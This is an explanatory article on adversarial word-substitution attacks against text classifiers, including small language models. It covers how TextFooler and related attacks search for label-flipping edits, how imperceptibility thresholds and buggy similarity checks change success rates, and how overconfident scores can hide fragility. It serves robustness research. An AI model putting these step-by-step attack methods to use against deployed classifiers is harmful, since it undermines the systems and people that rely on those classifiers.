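# How imperceptibility thresholds change the share of texts that adversarial attacks can flip

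## How text attacks are constrained and what makes a sample attackable

A text classifier assigns a passage of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels film reviews positive or negative. An adversarial attack edits a passage until the classifier's label changes, under constraints that keep the edited passage close to the original. Without constraints, an attack would be trivial, since anyone can turn a positive review into a negative one by rewriting it. Researchers therefore set an imperceptibility threshold, which is the largest distance from the original at which an edited text still counts as an adversarial example. Under a tighter threshold, fewer samples have an edit that flips their label. How many fewer depends on the distance measure, the edits the attack may use and how thoroughly it searches.

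### A word-substitution attack from start to finish

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. Much of the later work on thresholds starts from this attack. TextFooler is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can submit a text and see the classifier's label and confidence score but knows nothing about the model's architecture or parameters.

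Suppose a classifier labels an invented review, "The plot drags but the acting is superb", positive with a confidence of 0.91. TextFooler first measures each word's importance by deleting the words one at a time, querying the classifier again and recording how far the positive score falls. If the score drops to 0.55 without "superb", to 0.83 without "acting" and to 0.90 without "plot", and rises to 0.97 without "drags", the importance scores are 0.36, 0.08, 0.01 and −0.06. When deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the fall in the old one, which moves that word further up the ranking. It then sorts the words by importance and removes stop words, common function words such as "the", "but" and "is", from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

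Then it works down the list. For "superb", it collects the 50 nearest words among counter-fitted word embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It drops any candidate that is too far from "superb" or is a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a text into a vector, to compare the new sentence with the old one. It also drops candidates that move the sentence vector too far.

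Say three candidates are left, "splendid", "impressive" and "sumptuous", and the classifier gives them positive scores of 0.84, 0.77 and 0.62. None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps the swap that lowers the confidence most, "sumptuous", and moves on to "acting". Here "playing" lowers the score to 0.44 and "performing" lowers it to 0.47, so both flip the label. TextFooler then takes the flipping candidate with the highest sentence similarity, whatever its score, and stops. The result might be "The plot drags but the performing is sumptuous", with two of eight words changed. If the list had run out with the label still positive, the attack would have failed on this review.

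*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) breaks attacks of this kind into four components: a goal (here, any wrong label), a transformation that proposes edits, a set of constraints, and a search method that chooses which permitted edits to try and in what order. TextFooler's search method is greedy and never undoes a swap, which keeps the number of queries low but means it can miss an easier way to reach a wrong label.

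### Distances in place of invisibility

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Adding a tiny amount to every pixel gives a picture that looks the same to anyone, and the overall size of the change is a fair stand-in for what people can see. Text has no such move. Letters and words are discrete, so the smallest possible edit is one whole character, and there is no word a hair's breadth away from "superb". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that a truly indistinguishable change lacks a clear analogue in text. (Look-alike letters and zero-width characters come close, but the word-swapping attacks do not use them.)

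Attackers settle for constraints weaker than true imperceptibility, and which ones they choose depends on their purpose. Morris and colleagues list four kinds: the edited text should keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original characters, or arouse no suspicion of tampering. A plagiarist trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who share an illegally copied PDF know it has been tampered with and don't care, as long as they can read it.

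To enforce any of these constraints automatically, an attack needs a numerical measure. The simplest is the share of words changed. Another is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Both are easy to compute, but neither measures changes in meaning. Morris and colleagues use Shakespeare's line about "a summer's day" as their example. Changing it to "a winter's day" alters one word of eight and takes four character replacements. Writing "5umm3r's" takes only two, and any reader still recognises the season.

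Embedding distances try to do better. The word-embedding distance compares the vector of the old word with that of the new one, usually as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. An attack applies it swap by swap, so even a very tight limit leaves the number of swaps open. The sentence-embedding distance compares whole passages in the same way. If $\mathbf{h}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ are the vectors of the original and the edited text, each scaled to length one, the distance is

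$$\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}) = 1 - \mathbf{h}^{T}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}.$$

Two texts have a cosine distance of 0 if their vectors point the same way and 1 if the vectors are at right angles. Many attacks instead set a minimum cosine similarity, where a similarity of at least 0.9 is equivalent to a distance of at most 0.1. Whether a small distance means that readers would find the meaning unchanged has to be tested, and human judgments have often differed from the encoder's scores.

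### The minimum perturbation size

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) defines how easy a single sample is to attack, whereas most papers on attacks report one number for a whole dataset. Its definitions let us say exactly what changes when an imperceptibility threshold moves.

They divide constraints into two stages. Pre-transformation constraints govern which edits an attack may try at all: leave stop words alone, keep the part of speech, take replacements only from a list of synonyms. Together these fix the permitted set $\mathcal{A}$, which contains every edited text the attack could in principle produce from the sample. A distance constraint then keeps only those members of $\mathcal{A}$ that satisfy

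$$\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the imperceptibility threshold.

Now drop the threshold for a moment and look at all the texts in the permitted set that change the prediction. The closest of them to the original gives the minimum perturbation size. For sample $n$ and model $\mathcal{F}_k$ it is

$$\hat{\delta}_n^{(k)} = \min_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{F}_k(\mathbf{x}) \ne \mathcal{F}_k(\mathbf{x}_n)} \mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}_n, \mathbf{x}).$$

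The minimum distance is taken only over edits that change the model's prediction, so a rewording at distance 0.01 does not count if the label stays the same. If no permitted edit changes the prediction, it is natural to define the minimum as infinite.

Raina and Gales then use two thresholds. A sample is attackable if $\hat{\delta}_n^{(k)} < \epsilon_a$, with $\epsilon_a$ strict, and robust if $\hat{\delta}_n^{(k)} > \epsilon_r$, with $\epsilon_r$ looser. The samples in between are neither. Their reason for the gap is that the thresholds that come with published attacks often let unnatural texts through, so a flip somewhere inside the default limit is poor evidence that a sample is fragile. The attackable fraction is the share of all $N$ samples that are attackable at a given threshold:

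$$f(\epsilon_a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{\delta}_n^{(k)} < \epsilon_a\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. They also call a sample universally attackable for a group of models if it is attackable for every model in the group. The universal fraction can therefore never exceed the fraction for the hardest model to attack.

All these quantities depend on the model, the permitted set and the distance measure. Adding a new source of synonyms to an attack enlarges the permitted set and can lower the minimum distance, even though the text and the model stay the same.

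### Ten samples

Suppose ten reviews, A to J, have these minimum perturbation sizes in sentence-embedding distance: 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.14, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31, 0.42 and, for J, infinity, because no permitted edit flips it. The curve plots the number of reviews whose minimum size is below each threshold.

| Threshold | Attackable samples | Attackable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B | 20% |
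| 0.10 | A to C | 30% |
| 0.15 | A to E | 50% |
| 0.20 | A to F | 60% |
| 0.35 | A to H | 80% |
| 0.50 | A to I | 90% |
| 1.00 | A to I | 90% |

The fraction of attackable samples can only rise or stay level as the threshold loosens, because a sample whose minimum perturbation size is below 0.10 is also below 0.15. Plotted against the threshold, the fraction is the cumulative distribution of the minimum perturbation sizes. It rises fastest where many samples have their minimum, so a small change in the threshold there changes the fraction a lot. Loosening the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 20 percentage points here.

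In their study of TextFooler, Raina and Gales used thresholds of 0.15 for attackable and 0.35 for robust. With those values, A to E are attackable, I and J are robust, and F, G and H fall in between. The share of flipped samples levels off at 90% because loosening the distance limit can't flip J. Only a different permitted set could.

### Why a measured curve is a lower bound

The definition requires the smallest successful edit, and finding it for certain would mean trying every possible edit. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited versions. For a 20-word sentence with 50 replacements per word, that is about $10^{34}$. Attacks therefore use heuristic searches, which are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

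A sample's minimum perturbation size is the smallest distance from the original among all successful edits. A search can overestimate this minimum or miss the sample altogether, but it cannot underestimate it, because any successful edit it finds is at least that far from the original. The measured attackable fraction is therefore a lower bound on the true fraction at every threshold. Suppose review C has a true minimum of 0.08, but the search finds only an edit at 0.17. The measured fraction is then 20% instead of 30% at a threshold of 0.10, and 40% instead of 50% at 0.15. By 0.20 the two fractions match again.

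TextFooler is particularly susceptible to this kind of error because it does not minimise distance until the last swap. Before then, it picks the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most. At the last swap, it picks the closest of the candidates that flip the label.

The share of samples an attack flips can depend heavily on its search method. Yoo and colleagues compared several search methods against the same model with the same permitted edits and constraints. On short film reviews, with BERT (a widely used language model from Google) as the classifier and replacements from a lexical database called HowNet, TextFooler's method of ranking words by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of the samples. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of 60 edited texts and recombines them over up to 20 rounds, succeeded on 82.4%, but it used about 2,000 queries per sample instead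 of about 60. For at least 28.8% of the samples, then, TextFooler's method failed even though a successful edit existed within the same constraints. The choice of search method mattered far less when the replacements came from counter-fitted embeddings, with success rates of 17.0% for TextFooler's method and 21.8% for particle swarm optimisation.

If an experimenter records the smallest distance found for each sample and then counts the samples within each threshold, the share of attackable samples never falls as the threshold loosens. Rerunning a greedy search at each threshold may produce a dip that is an artefact of the search, because a looser limit can allow an early swap that looks promising but leads to a dead end.

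### Success rate, accuracy after attack and attackable fraction

Papers report attack results as several different rates, which differ mainly in their denominators. TextAttack is an open-source library that rebuilds published attacks from shared parts. Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run on 200 samples. The model got 43 of them wrong before any attack, so the library skipped those and attacked the other 157, succeeding on 128 and failing on 29.

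The attack success rate divides by the samples attacked: 128 of 157, or 81.5%. Raina and Gales call the same quantity the fooling rate. Accuracy after attack divides by all samples and counts those the model still gets right: 29 of 200, or 14.5%. One follows from the other once the original accuracy is known, here 157 of 200, or 78.5%:

$$\text{accuracy after attack} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

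The attackable fraction also divides by all samples, but its numerator counts any change of prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. The 128 successes alone give 64%. If all 43 skipped samples also had a successful edit within the threshold, the fraction would be 171 of 200, or 85.5%. This run doesn't show how many of them do, and successes that the search missed could raise the fraction further.

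Converting accuracies to success rates is useful for reading older results. Jin and colleagues report accuracies before and after attack. On film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% and a simpler convolutional network's from 78.0% to 2.8%. The drops are nearly equal, at 74.5 and 75.2 percentage points, but the success rates are 86.6% and 96.4% because the convolutional network classified fewer reviews correctly before the attack.

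### The default constraints of four attacks

Four attacks recur in the experiments on thresholds. TextFooler draws its replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. BAE hides the original word from BERT, while BERT-Attack leaves it in place. PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, and ranks words by combining their importance with the effect of their best available swap. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the default limits. The maximum distances in the table are the same limits restated as 1 minus cosine.

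| Attack | Replacement words | Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Maximum USE distance | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours | 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.122 | no limit |
| BAE | 50 proposals from BERT | none | 0.936 | 0.064 | no limit |
| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from BERT | none | 0.2 | 0.8 | at most 40% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none | none | no limit |

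The TextAttack versions of TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack all leave stop words unchanged and never change the same word twice. TextFooler and BAE also check the part of speech, though both allow nouns and verbs to replace each other. PWWS has no distance constraint, so its minimum perturbation size is undefined until an experimenter chooses a distance measure. In BAE and BERT-Attack, the sentence encoder is the only check on meaning. Both attacks therefore depend on it heavily, especially BAE, where BERT does not see the word it replaces and "terrible" fits the gap in "the acting is ___" as well as "superb" does.

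The sentence limits range from a distance of 0.064 to no limit. TextAttack's maintainers advise against comparing the attacks in their default form, because a higher success rate may result only from a looser constraint.

The TextFooler paper gives 0.7 as the minimum word cosine, but comments in the TextAttack library put the value in the released code at 0.5. The sentence limit of 0.878 comes from a bug. The library defines angular similarity as 1 minus the angle divided by π. TextFooler's code sets a minimum of 0.5 but omits the division, so it rejects any text more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from its reference, and the cosine of 0.5 radians is 0.878. With the division, the same setting would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees, so the bug made the attack considerably stricter than its nominal setting.

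BAE inherited the same code with a nominal threshold of 0.8, equivalent to 0.2 radians. TextAttack converts this to an angular similarity of 0.936 but applies it as a cosine. The cosine of 0.2 radians is 0.980, so TextAttack's version of BAE is looser than intended. According to what its developers told TextAttack's maintainers, BERT-Attack varied the threshold by dataset, from 0.4 to 0.7 for long film reviews and from 0 to 0.2 for sentence pairs, and filtered the finished texts at the end. TextAttack uses 0.2 for every dataset.

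The effect of a threshold also depends on what text the encoder compares. For TextFooler and BAE, TextAttack compares only a 15-word window around the latest change. In a long review, the attack therefore ignores a swap in the first sentence when it checks one in the last, and it never checks the text as a whole. TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* automatically gives passages shorter than the window a similarity of 1, the highest score, so the eight-word review about the superb acting would never face the sentence constraint. The film-review sentences that Jin and colleagues attacked average only 20 words, and the shorter ones escape the check in the same way. BERT-Attack, by contrast, compares full texts of any length.

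The text used for comparison matters even more. The library's versions of BAE and BERT-Attack compare each edited text with the original. TextFooler compares it with the version just before the latest swap, so the text can drift. Each swap may turn the sentence vector by up to 0.5 radians. Three such swaps in the same direction would turn it by 1.5 radians, reducing its cosine similarity with the original to 0.07, even though each swap would satisfy the constraint.

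Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of this leniency by keeping TextFooler's thresholds but comparing each edited text with the original. Against BERT, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. TextFooler could therefore no longer flip most of the news stories it had flipped under the nominal limit of 0.878. The lower-bound argument fails for such successes because a search that measures distance from a moving reference can count a sample as attackable at a threshold that its edited text does not meet when compared with the original.

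## Sweeping the threshold on several Transformer classifiers

Raina and Gales varied the imperceptibility threshold while keeping the attack, data and models fixed. At each threshold, they plotted the share of samples that TextFooler could flip.

The experiments used two datasets. SST-2, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with 6,920 for training, 872 for validation and 1,820 for testing. Twitter Emotions contains tweets labelled as sadness, love, anger, surprise, joy or fear, with 16,000 for training and 2,000 each for validation and testing.

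The four classifiers are Transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models, and each has about 110 million parameters. BERT was first trained to fill in hidden words, XLNet to predict words in shuffled orders, and ELECTRA to spot words that another network had swapped in. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. After training on SST-2, BERT classified 91.8% of sentences correctly, XLNet 93.6%, and RoBERTa and ELECTRA 94.7% each. On the tweets, all four scored between 92.3% and 93.4%.

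The sweep covers BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the validation data. Raina and Gales held ELECTRA back to test a detector that predicts, without running an attack, which samples are attackable.

The sweep measures perturbation size using both TextFooler's word distance and its sentence distance, but the paper does not explain how they combine into one number. Presumably a single threshold caps both. If so, at a threshold of 0.15, every replacement word must lie within 0.15 of the word it replaces, and the sentence vector may move by no more than 0.15. TextFooler's defaults are 0.5 for words and 0.122 for sentences, so this threshold would be far tighter on words and slightly looser on sentences.

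### Where 0.15 and 0.35 come from

Raina and Gales chose the thresholds of 0.15 for attackable and 0.35 for robust by inspecting their plots of the SST-2 curves. They gave no formula for the choice and did not consult human readers.

Raina and Gales (2023) had used the same procedure on photographs in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They attacked three image classifiers (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. They measured perturbation size as the largest change to any single pixel value. Their main attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the classifier's error, then moves every pixel once, by the same amount, in its own direction. From the resulting curves, they set the attackable threshold at 0.05 and the robust threshold at 0.39.

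They then switched to projected gradient descent, which takes eight smaller steps and recomputes the direction at each one. They lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10 because this attack is stronger. This reduced the cutoff above which a picture counted as robust to about a quarter of its old value, though the pictures and classifiers did not change.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.39 is about 100 of the 255 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. The robust threshold therefore doesn't estimate where people start to see a difference. Raina and Gales used two thresholds because people vary in what they find imperceptible and any computed distance only approximates their judgment, which makes a single cut-off hard to defend.

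When Raina and Gales later ran BAE on the text classifiers, they moved the attackable threshold from 0.15 to 0.03 to get a comparable number of attackable samples. This is a sensible way to get groups of a workable size, but it means that the text thresholds, too, are not measured limits of what readers overlook.

### How many samples lie on each side

The paper plots the curves but gives no table of the fractions. Its detectors' scores still put bounds on ELECTRA's curve at both thresholds.

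Those scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged samples that really are attackable) and recall (the share of attackable samples that the detector flags). A detector that flags every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the attackable fraction $f$, so its F1 score is $2f/(1+f)$. Raina and Gales report the best F1 score over all cut-offs, and flagging everything is one of the cut-offs. The reported score is therefore at least $2f/(1+f)$, which rearranges to

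$$f \le \frac{\text{F1}}{2 - \text{F1}}.$$

The weakest detector of attackable SST-2 sentences scored 0.243, so at most 13.8% of the test sentences were attackable on ELECTRA. The same calculation applies to robust sentences, and the remaining sentences lie between the thresholds.

| Minimum perturbation size on ELECTRA | SST-2 | Twitter Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 (attackable) | at most 13.8% | at most 29.6% |
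| Between 0.15 and 0.35 (neither) | at least 57.3% | at least 65.2% |
| Above 0.35 (robust) | at most 28.9% | at most 5.2% |

On SST-2, the attackable fraction rises from at most 13.8% at a threshold of 0.15 to at least 71.1% at 0.35. Most samples have a minimum perturbation size in that range, so the choice of threshold matters most there.

With its default limits, TextFooler flipped 76.1% of the test sentences that ELECTRA had classified correctly, or about 72% of all test sentences. Tightening the threshold to 0.15 removes at least four fifths of those flips. If one threshold caps both the word and sentence distances, the drop must come from the word limit, because the sentence limit is looser at 0.15 than in the default attack.

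Raina and Gales keep the middle samples in the data, counting them as not attackable when they train a detector to find attackable samples and as not robust when they train one to find robust samples. In the first task, a sentence that flips at 0.16 therefore gets the same label as one that never flips. *SALMAN* (2025), which ranks samples by how much a language model distorts the distances between inputs, compares only the most robust 1% with the most fragile 1%. On GPT-2, edits of the same size changed the fragile group's outputs more. This supports the ranking at its two ends but doesn't test the samples in between.

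### Samples that are attackable on every model

A sample is universally attackable if it is attackable on every model in the group. Suppose a review has minimum perturbation sizes of 0.06 on BERT, 0.11 on XLNet and 0.19 on RoBERTa. At a threshold of 0.15, it is attackable on BERT and XLNet but not on RoBERTa, so it is not universally attackable. It becomes universally attackable only once the threshold passes 0.19, the largest of the three sizes.

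Each model's own curve counts a review at or before the threshold where the universal curve counts it, so the universal curve lies on or below all of them. Adding a model to the group can only lower the universal curve or leave it unchanged. Raina and Gales found the universal curve below the individual ones for both pictures and text.

How far the universal fraction falls below the fractions for individual models depends on whether the models are weak on the same samples. If three models can each be flipped on 40% of the samples, the universal fraction could be anywhere from 0%, if no sample flips on all three, to 40%, if the overlap is complete. At looser thresholds, some overlap can become unavoidable. If each model flips on 80% of the samples, at least 40% must flip on all three.

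At a threshold of 0.15, the F1 bound implies that at most 5.4% of SST-2 sentences and 17.6% of tweets were attackable on all four text classifiers. At most 1.9% of the sentences and 2.8% of the tweets were attackable only on ELECTRA.

The definition of universal attackability takes the minimum separately for each classifier, so a single edited text does not have to flip every model. For example, BERT may flip when "superb" becomes "sumptuous", while RoBERTa flips only on a different swap.

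### What a gap between two models can mean

With TextFooler's default limits, the success rates on SST-2 test sentences were 85.4% for RoBERTa, 80.7% for BERT, 79.1% for XLNet and 76.1% for ELECTRA. RoBERTa's rate was 9.3 percentage points higher than ELECTRA's, although the two models were equally accurate before the attack. With about 1,700 attacked sentences per model, each rate has a sampling error of around one point, which could easily explain the gap between BERT and XLNet but not the one between RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raina and Gales report only one figure per model, so we can't tell from their results how much the rate would change if the same model were trained again.

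A real gap still has two possible explanations. Label-changing edits may be closer to the original sentences for RoBERTa, which would make its true minimum perturbation sizes smaller. Or such edits may be equally close for both models but easier for TextFooler to find on RoBERTa. TextFooler uses the classifier's confidence score to choose its edits, and two models can assign the same labels to every text with very different scores.

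Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of confidence by changing the scores and nothing else. A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label and converts the logits $l_i$ into probabilities. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ first gives

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

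A temperature well below 1 pushes the probability of the top label towards 1, and a high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Neither changes the top label, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in order. The same edited texts therefore flip both the original and the rescaled classifier, so each sample's minimum perturbation size stays the same.

A low temperature, though, can keep TextFooler's search from identifying the important words. Suppose the positive logit of the review about the superb acting is 4 above the negative one, and deleting "superb" cuts the gap to 1. The positive score falls from 0.982 to 0.731, so the word has an importance of 0.25. At a temperature of 0.05, the gaps become 80 and 20, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both scores to exactly 1, so "superb" has an importance of 0, the same as "the".

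Raina and colleagues tested this on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, using TextAttack's default settings. The table gives accuracy before and during the TextFooler attack, averaged over training runs. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT.

| Model | Before attack | Under attack, normal confidence | Under attack, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 89.0% | 17.8% | 54.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.3% | 17.0% | 53.6% |
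| BERT | 85.1% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Rescaling DeBERTa's scores tripled its accuracy under attack and cut TextFooler's success rate from 80.0% to 38.9%. At normal confidence, the three models differ by at most 4 points, far less than rescaling changes any one of them. Rescaling also moves BERT from the most robust of the three to the least. The illusory gain was larger on AG News, where DeBERTa's accuracy under attack rose from 31.6% to 84.8%.

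The word rankings support the explanation. The rank correlation between TextFooler's importance scores on the normal and the overconfident DeBERTa averaged only 0.29 across the film reviews, where 1 would mean an identical order. Underconfidence weakened the attack less on film reviews, raising accuracy under attack to 21.0%, but on AG News it raised that accuracy to 59.2%.

An attacker with access to the logits can undo the effect. Raina and colleagues fitted a new temperature on labelled validation data, ran TextFooler on the recalibrated copy and then fed the edited texts to the original classifier. The overconfident DeBERTa's accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The same calibration left the underconfident version at 21.9%, and its accuracy fell back to 17.8% only when they searched directly for the temperature that made the attack strongest.

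Developers can create the same illusion of robustness by accident. Raina and colleagues traced it to gradient normalisation, a training step that rescales every update to a fixed length. A DeBERTa model trained with this step, but otherwise in the standard way, kept 47.2% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 18.8% after the attacker recalibrated it. Training the model at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy after recalibration to 26.8%.

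Raina and Gales did not recalibrate the models in their threshold sweep, so confidence could explain part of the gaps. It probably explains little, because they used a standard training recipe, and recalibrating an ordinarily trained DeBERTa changed its accuracy under TextFooler by only 0.02 points.

### Language models as classifiers

An attack that sees only a classifier's labels cannot be misled by its confidence scores. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an attack and tests it on BERT-style classifiers and two small language models, Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion).

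PivotAttack first searches for a small group of words that keep the prediction from changing. To test a candidate group, it holds those words fixed, perturbs the others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", it picks "hard" and "resist". It then replaces those words with near neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, preferring replacements that keep the sentence vector close to the original.

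Liang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset and allowed 100 queries per text. Each cell in the table gives the success rate followed by the average share of words changed. "Zero-shot" means the language model was prompted for a label without any training on the task, and "fine-tuned" means it was trained on the task. DistilBERT and ALBERT are compact versions of BERT.

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
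|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9.7% / 1.0% | 8.6% / 1.2% | 11.7% / 1.0% | 39.8% / 0.6% | 16.1% / 1.0% | 3.9% / 1.6% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% / 1.9% | 37.1% / 1.8% | 41.0% / 1.7% | 88.7% / 1.0% | 93.5% / 1.1% | 46.2% / 1.2% |
| Film reviews | 47.5% / 5.9% | 33.5% / 6.2% | 39.4% / 6.1% | 62.2% / 4.8% | 44.1% / 6.4% | 32.1% / 6.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% / 2.2% | 11.7% / 1.5% | 15.4% / 1.3% | 34.9% / 1.2% | 21.8% / 1.7% | 6.5% / 2.0% |
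| SST-2 | 30.6% / 6.4% | 32.4% / 6.5% | 51.1% / 6.2% | 54.6% / 5.9% | 52.6% / 6.1% | 29.6% / 6.4% |

Training on the task affected the attack success rate more than the type of model did. On SST-2, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 cut the rate from 52.6% to 29.6%, almost the same as the 30.6% for BERT. Successful attacks changed about the same share of words in all three cases.

The high attack success rates on Yahoo may partly reflect errors the models made before any attack. The task has ten topics, and Gemma 3 initially chose the right one for only 19.6% of the questions and zero-shot Qwen2.5 for 23.7%. Liang and colleagues define the success rate as the proportion of successfully misclassified examples, but do not say whether they exclude questions the model already got wrong. If they count those as successes, the earlier errors make up 80.4 of Gemma 3's 88.7 points, and the attack adds only 8.3.

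Text length explains most of the variation in the share of words changed. A Yelp review averages 133 words and a film review 18, so changing 1.0% and 5.9% of the words, as the attacks on BERT did, means changing about one word in each. Length also helps explain the low success rates on Yelp, since 100 queries are too few to test every word of an average review.

PivotAttack's threshold on the share of words changed starts loose and tightens towards a base level as the attack runs out of queries, so the success rates above do not belong to any single point on a threshold curve. Liang and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold of 10% on an LSTM, an older type of network. Success on film reviews fell from 50.6% to 47.2%, as expected when an 18-word review has room for only one swap. On Yelp it fell from 16.8% to 14.4%. The threshold explains that drop less well, because it allows 13 changes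 in an average review and successful attacks changed about two words on average.

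## Changing the attack method changes which samples are attackable

In the second half of their text experiments, Raina and Gales kept the same classifiers and datasets but changed the attack. They remeasured every sample's minimum perturbation size with BAE, then compared the success rates of four attacks: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and IGA (Improved Genetic Algorithm). Like TextFooler, IGA takes its replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings, but it keeps a population of edited texts and recombines the more promising ones over many rounds.

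Whether a text can be flipped can depend on which edits the attack is allowed to make. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, gives the example of a review that reads "the acting is amateurish", which a classifier correctly labels negative. DeepWordBug, which edits characters, drops a letter to produce "aateurish". Another character attack changes one letter to produce "amateirish". IGA replaces the word with "enthusiastic". All three edits turn the label positive, but an attack limited to close synonyms can't make any of them. It fails unless it finds another edit that flips the label, perhaps one further from the original text.

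### Why 0.15 for TextFooler became 0.03 for BAE

Raina and Gales lowered the attackable threshold for BAE because TextFooler limits two distances and BAE only one. They left the robust threshold at 0.35. If a single threshold caps both of TextFooler's distances, the size of an edit is the larger of the two:

$$\delta_{\text{TextFooler}} = \max(d_{\text{word}},\ d_{\text{sentence}}), \qquad \delta_{\text{BAE}} = d_{\text{sentence}}.$$

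Suppose "sumptuous" lies 0.30 from "superb" in the word embedding, and swapping them moves the sentence vector by 0.02. TextFooler would measure the size of this edit as 0.30, while BAE would measure the same edit as 0.02. Sentence distances tend to be small because a swap in a 20-word sentence leaves the other 19 words unchanged.

The same threshold can therefore be strict for one attack and lax for another. A threshold of 0.15 removes most of TextFooler's flips on ELECTRA, but it is more than twice BAE's default limit of 0.064.

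### Two rankings of the same samples

If switching to BAE only shrank the minimum perturbation sizes and kept the samples in the same order, a new threshold could identify the same samples as attackable. To check this, Raina and Gales ranked the validation samples by minimum perturbation size under each attack and compared the rankings.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes and looks only at their order. For $n$ samples without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between sample $i$'s two ranks, it is

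$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two attacks put the samples in the same order of difficulty, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five reviews rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from easiest to hardest to attack with TextFooler, and the same reviews rank 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 with BAE. The squared differences between the ranks are 4, 9, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/(5 × 24) = −0.1.

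The correlations between TextFooler and BAE were not much further from zero:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.059 | 0.123 | 0.165 |
| Twitter Emotions | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.087 |

Two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation of about 0.03 across 872 sentences and 0.02 across 2,000 tweets by chance. Most values in the table are too large to be explained by chance, so the two attacks agree slightly. For BERT on SST-2 and RoBERTa on the tweets, even slight agreement is uncertain.

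Knowing that TextFooler can easily flip a sentence barely helps predict whether BAE can. If 1,000 sentences were ranked by how easily each attack flips them, and the two rankings were unrelated, about 10 of TextFooler's 100 easiest sentences would also be among BAE's 100 easiest. At the highest correlation in the table, the number would be about 16, assuming the two sets of ranks are related in the usual bell-curve way. Describing a sentence as attackable is therefore incomplete without naming the attack and the model.

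Pictures behave very differently. When Raina and Gales compared FGSM with projected gradient descent, the rank correlations ran from 0.840 to 0.951 across three classifiers and two image collections. Even at 0.840, the same calculation gives an overlap of about 62 of the 100 easiest pictures. They then compared FGSM with four more attacks:

- the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps
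- L-BFGS and C&W (Carlini and Wagner), which treat the search for a small change as an optimisation problem
- JSMA, which picks out the most influential pixels and changes only those

All the correlations were again above 0.8. Raina and Gales concluded that for pictures, only the thresholds need adjusting when the attack changes. *OTI* (2026) fits that conclusion. It scores a picture by the texture of the object in it, without using any classifier, and the score separates pictures that are easy to attack from hard ones across a range of attacks. Because the score uses no information about the attack, it would be unlikely to work across attacks if each one ranked the pictures in a different order.

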